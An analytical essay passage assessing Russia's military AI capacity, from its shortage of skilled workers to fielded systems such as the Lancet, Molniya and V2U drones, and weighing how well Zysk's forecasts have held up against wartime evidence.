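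The shortage began before the war. Defense One (2022), an American news site on military affairs, lists a lack of personnel and dependence on imports among the reasons Russia was already behind in AI in 2021. CNA also describes a significant brain drain among young Russians who wanted to work in technology. In a 2019 survey by the Levada Centre, a Russian polling organisation, more than half of Russians aged 18 to 24 said they were considering moving abroad permanently. Most people who consider emigrating never do, so the poll is better evidence of discontent than of departures.

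The arms industry's skilled workforce was also ageing. In her 2020 article, Zysk cited figures given in 2018 by Andrei Ilnitsky, an adviser to the defence ministry. The average age of highly qualified employees was over 50. Of the industry's researchers with doctorates, 70 per cent were over 60, and about half of those were over 70. More than half of its 1,300 enterprises were short of staff. Older engineers may know a great deal about missiles and radars, which helps when adding new software to an old weapon, but they are less likely to have trained in machine learning. Many will have retired since 2018.

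Russian officials put much of their hope in education, arguing that the country's strength in science and mathematics will make it a leading AI power. There is some support for this. CSET reports that 63 per cent of Russians aged 25 to 34 have completed higher education, one of the highest rates in its comparison with members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Zysk, citing Dear's 2019 article, writes that fewer than 1 per cent of Russian graduates took a degree in information technology, communications or another technological subject.

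That figure is probably wrong or based on an unusually narrow definition. A statistical series, *Russia - Graduates to Tertiary Education in ICT*, puts the share of graduates who studied information and communication technology at 4.8 to 5.2 per cent in each year from 2016 to 2019, and ranks Russia 11th among the countries compared in 2019. Russia has many graduates, so five per cent is a respectable supply. The number of people who could learn to build AI is higher still, since many good machine-learning engineers studied mathematics or physics.

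University rankings give a mixed picture. Zysk notes that Moscow State University, the highest-ranked Russian institution in computer science, fell from 43rd in the world in 2017 to 60th in 2018 and 78th in 2019. The drop may partly reflect the ranking method, because a university's teaching rarely changes that fast. The Carnegie Moscow Center thought Russia was doing quite well, with 16 universities on a list of the world's 684 best for computer science. Russia seems to have trained plenty of capable programmers before the war but had more trouble persuading them to stay.

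The government has responded by training more people in AI. More than 3,000 students enrolled in master's programmes in AI in 2022, and some universities let students work on real projects for companies such as Sberbank, Gazprom Neft and Russian Railways. That October, over 19,000 schoolteachers took an online course in AI. Doctors and lawyers could also take a special module. These courses may help people use AI, but an online course for teachers does not train anyone to design a guidance system. The master's students are more relevant, but there are far fewer of them than there were IT workers who left in the first weeks of the war, even by the lower estimate.

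The armed forces have their own scheme, which since 2013 has let conscripts with scientific training spend their compulsory service in research units, known in Russian as *nauchnye roty*, or scientific companies. The defence ministry planned to move 20 of these units to ERA by 2020. Zysk counted eight there in March 2021, in a chapter for Chatham House, and there were still eight in 2022, so progress appears to have stopped.

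The units at ERA work for the Aerospace Forces, the directorate that looks after Russia's nuclear warheads, and the military's mapping and weather services, among others. Conscription lasts only a year, barely enough to learn a complicated project, so the scheme depends on persuading people to stay. The ministry offers them posts as lieutenants or civilian specialists, and ERA's officers and civilian employees are supposed to get housing on the Black Sea coast. According to Zysk, many former conscripts continue their research at military institutes, but she considers the scheme helpful rather than large enough to solve the wider problem. Chatham House reported in 2025 that ERA has also been recruiting from universities and civilian research institutes.

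The government has introduced research grants, labour-market incentives and simpler rules for hiring foreigners to keep specialists in the country. Zysk doubts that such measures will make much difference while the economy deteriorates and repression grows. Grants can make laboratory jobs more attractive, but they don't remove the risk of mobilisation, which some programmers left to avoid.

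## What AI has Russia fielded, and does the war in Ukraine bear Zysk out?

In the 2023 study, Zysk reviews Russian AI programmes in seven areas, from command systems to weapons factories. Officials had only announced some of them, manufacturers made large claims for others, and Russian forces had used a few in Ukraine. The table covers the main areas and includes examples Zysk added in the 2024 chapter.

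| Area | What officials or makers announced | Evidence of use that Zysk gives |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI to sort information at the National Defence Management Centre; ISBU, a system that proposes courses of action | A reported trial of ISBU in a 2019 exercise |
| Drones and robots | More than 100 types at various stages; loitering munitions that find their own targets | Lancet-3 strikes in Ukraine, without proof that the drone chose the targets |
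| Nuclear forces | Autonomy for the Poseidon underwater drone and Burevestnik cruise missile; AI in the guidance of the Sarmat and Kinzhal missiles | None for the AI |
| Electronic warfare | Bylina, a system that ranks enemy signals and jams them | None |
| Cyber and influence | AI to support attacks and propaganda | About 800 cyberattacks in the first five weeks of the invasion; a fake video of President Zelensky calling for surrender |

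The entries for the ground forces are mostly plans. Designers were reportedly developing the T-14 Armata tank to fight autonomously, and the army planned to test two ground robots, the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta, in "experimental military service". Military journals are no more reliable as a guide to what Russia has. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) found in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* that the debates of Russian military scholars do not fully match what the armed forces plan and build.

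Ukrainian preparation and help from an American cyber team limited the damage from the cyberattacks, and Zysk does not show what AI contributed to them. The fake video is clearer evidence of AI use, because the software that makes such videos normally relies on machine learning, though a fake video is far from being a weapon.

### What makers claimed for their drones

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and destroys a target by crashing into it. Russia's best known is the Lancet-3, made by ZALA Aero, a company linked to Kalashnikov. In the 2024 chapter, Zysk writes that the Lancet-3 is supposed to find and destroy a target without human guidance, and to return to its operator if it finds none. ZALA also claims that its KUB-LA drone can use AI to select and attack targets. Neither drone appears in the 2023 inventory.

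CSIS has since looked more closely at how Russia uses the Lancet, and reports that a separate reconnaissance drone finds the target. Operators on the ground then select it and send the Lancet its position and a picture. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature that steers the drone into a moving vehicle on the final approach. This is a much easier task for AI than selecting the target.

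Even this assistance may be less common than ZALA suggests. The company credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

Kronshtadt, a maker of large drones, made bolder claims but has delivered less. In 2021 it presented the Grom, a combat drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and CSIS found no sign that Russia had used such a swarm. Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in combat, so the lack of any sign of use means the swarm probably never got beyond a concept. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

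### How Zysk's assessment changed

In 2023 Zysk based her verdict of "early stages of maturity" on how little AI the armed forces had deployed. Her 2024 chapter keeps the verdict but drops this reason, and instead lists tasks for which Russia was testing or already using AI, including data analysis, loitering munitions and electronic warfare.

Other changes also make the chapter's assessment of Russia less pessimistic. It leaves out the phrase "rather bleak" and the forecast that Russia is unlikely to become a global leader in AI. Zysk added the evidence of sanctions evasion and higher arms production, and saw clear signs that the Russian military could learn and adapt, though it had been slow to start.

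Her diagnosis of the underlying problems did not change. She finished the study in early 2023, after Russia's retreats in autumn 2022, and the chapter about a year later, after Ukraine's counteroffensive had failed. The course of the war may explain the change of tone better than any news about AI, since most of what she added to the chapter concerns the war economy in general.

Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, was more cautious. He wrote in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) that it was often difficult to tell whether the defence ministry had used AI-enabled systems in Ukraine. But his forecast was close to Zysk's. He expected Russia to lag behind the United States and China in the near to medium term but still to pose real challenges. The evidence has improved since then, mainly because Ukrainian technicians have taken apart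 more of Russia's drones.

### Command software

Russia's defence ministry has been trying since the early 2000s to build a single automated system that links sensors, headquarters and weapons. One such network, for tactical units, reached production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it was vulnerable to jamming. CSIS finds that the war has pushed Russia towards separate tools for particular jobs. By early 2025, Russian military scholars admitted that Russia was still one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

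The most successful of the new tools is Glaz/Groza, software that connects drone crews to artillery. A drone operator marks a target on a screen, and the software works out the target's position and how the guns should aim. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the spot and the software corrects the aim. According to CSIS, this has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes. Units were testing the software in early 2024 and were using it fairly widely by August 2025.

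Little of this requires AI. Calculating a shell's path from firing tables is ordinary computing, so Glaz/Groza is mostly what Russian specialists call automation. Russia's clearest wartime improvement in command may therefore have come mostly from something other than machine learning.

Russian military specialists rate their country's AI as far more mature in processing images and other sensor data than in processing language. On a nine-step scale of technological readiness, they put the former at 6 to 9, from working prototypes to equipment in use, and the latter at only 1 to 3, the stage of early research. The specialists may overrate their own work, but they have little reason to rate their language software too low.

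The difference comes from the data the war provides. Drones produce many pictures of targets, and soldiers soon find out whether the software recognised them. In 2025 the defence ministry began systematically collecting drone video, flight data and strike results, partly to train AI. Language software has no comparable supply of examples, and the military has no certified system it can trust with secret documents.

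When planning and carrying out a mission, officers spend more than 55 per cent of their time on documents, so software that could read and draft them would save a great deal of work. ISBU, one of the command systems in Zysk's inventory, was supposed to go further and suggest what a commander should do. CSIS finds that such text-based decision support is still far from operational use. It may improve quickly, however, if Russian engineers adapt existing commercial language models, as CSIS expects.

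In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced another tactical system, Svod, which units were to begin testing that autumn. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was new or a reworking of earlier failed systems. The announcement alone is no reason to think the ministry has solved the old problem.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The V2U, a small attack drone, is the strongest evidence against the view that Russian military AI is still immature. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, which an operator could have used to stay in contact with the drone. Those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment but had a computer capable of running image-recognition software.

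Those later drones had no radio link, so nobody could have steered them after launch and jammers had no control signal to block. A drone without a link could simply be flying to a fixed point, but CSIS reports that the V2U runs a trained neural network that looks for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Together, the missing link and the software make a good case that the drones chose their own targets.

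The evidence that V2Us work as a swarm is weaker. They have flown in groups of six or seven, and CSIS suggests that they recognise one another by markings on their wings, though it acknowledges that it is inferring this. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route when they detected vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But the V2Us that Ukrainians recovered over the following two months still had modems, so a human operator may have been involved in the May attack. It is also unclear how observers could have known the planned route.

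Similar reports have continued through the second half of 2026. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow 2026), an opinion article in the Moscow Times, describes an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July in which a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. If CSIS is right about the V2U, the drone was probably not the first such weapon.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, while others only navigate without satellites. "Autonomous guidance" could describe either kind, so it is unclear whether the drones chose their own targets in Kyiv. Russia has also sent dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective than at night. Analysts suspect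 Russia is using these attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

Evidence on cyber operations is also firmer than it was when Zysk wrote. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, cites a report by the American AI company Anthropic, which found that Russian operators were handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic probably learned this from the use of its own models, which would mean the operators were relying on American AI.

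The CRINK Alliance Project's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), a US Army paper, reports that Russia has used a wide array of AI-enabled systems in Ukraine but that its AI sector is lagging. It attributes the lag to sanctions, capital flight and the departure of IT workers, and describes Russia's use of AI weapons as "varied, but insufficient".

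The Army analysts use the term "AI-enabled" loosely. In a caption, they apply it to much of the wrecked Russian equipment that Kyiv displayed in August 2022, although Zysk found only limited deployment of such systems several months later. Their judgement of the AI industry is more convincing, and it is consistent with the design of the V2U, whose small recognition program runs on a foreign commercial processor.

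### Who is doing the innovating?

The Army paper also describes Russian military culture as resistant to innovation from below, whereas CSIS credits volunteers and small workshops with some of the most useful wartime inventions. CSIS has the better evidence, because its researchers followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, while the Army paper cites only a news article about Russia falling behind in AI. However, volunteers who post on Telegram are likely to exaggerate their part in the war.

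The best example is the Molniya, a cheap attack drone that volunteers first built in garages. Reports of its use began in May 2024. After it proved effective, the government paid to expand production, and a company called Sudoplatov took over supervising manufacturing. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 Lancets. The first Molniyas cost around $300 each, while a Lancet costs an estimated $50,000.

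CSIS counts the Molniya as an AI-enabled drone because it can keep heading for a target after losing contact with its operator. Once the operator has picked the target, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. This ability is modest and perhaps closer to automation than to "intellectualization", but it makes jamming much less useful in the last moments of an attack.

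Volunteers also changed training. Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, grew from a small group of engineers into a network of drone schools in about 20 cities. The defence ministry modelled its Rubicon centre partly on such projects and absorbed some of the best volunteer units into it. In 2025 Archangel began helping Kalashnikov choose drones by independent designers for mass production.

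These cases are a serious problem for Zysk's argument that the state stifles innovation by directing it from the top, since Russia got the Molniya without the systemic reform she thought necessary. Officials did not have to judge whether the idea was promising, because soldiers had already tried it. Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with decentralised production, including "garage-level development and assembly". Zysk looked for new technology mainly in state centres, arms firms and large companies, and left the volunteers out of her inventory.

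Zysk's defenders can reply that volunteers were needed only because the official system had failed to supply drones and train crews. The government still decides which designs get money for mass production, and CSIS itself describes Russia's AI strategy as "tightly controlled from the top". In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, Russia's security service. The state can also disrupt what soldiers improvise. In 2024 it banned Discord, a foreign chat service that drone units used to share live video, before the units had a comparable replacement.

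The results also look much like what Zysk forecast. Russia has added narrow abilities to particular weapons, often with borrowed software and foreign parts, while its more ambitious projects have disappointed. It has not produced a working nationwide command system or a leading AI model of its own, either of which would have been strong evidence against her forecast. Kronshtadt was a private company, but it depended on government contracts, and its swarm failed in much the way Zysk's account would predict.

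Zysk's forecast has therefore proved more accurate than her explanation for it. Political favouritism and fear of failure still make sense as an explanation for expensive projects that take years to test. They explain less about a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, because a failed design loses little money and soldiers can report the result within days. Nobody can develop a nuclear-powered underwater drone this way, so volunteers cannot bypass the official system for much of Zysk's inventory. They may also contribute less after the war, when they have no front on which to test their ideas.

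The V2U does not settle the dispute, because CSIS does not identify its developer. It is also hard to reconcile with a forecast of small improvements. Its airframe is crude and its software has a narrow purpose, but a weapon that selects people to attack without human approval is a large change in how Russia fights.

Chatham House warned in 2021 against both exaggerating Russia's advanced weapons and playing them down. It advised analysts to judge each weapon by its production and deployment as well as its technology. By that standard, the Molniya currently matters more than the V2U, for which CSIS gives no production or launch figures. But Chatham House also warned that Russia's willingness to "take risks, fail, and try again" could bring breakthroughs in selected areas.

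Bendett made a related prediction in the CNAS paper: the further Russia thinks it has fallen behind, the more risk it may accept in using AI. This is consistent with Russia's handling of the V2U drone, which, according to CSIS, it has kept using and modifying despite civilian casualties. A government that tolerates such deaths can test unreliable autonomous weapons in combat much earlier than a more cautious government would.
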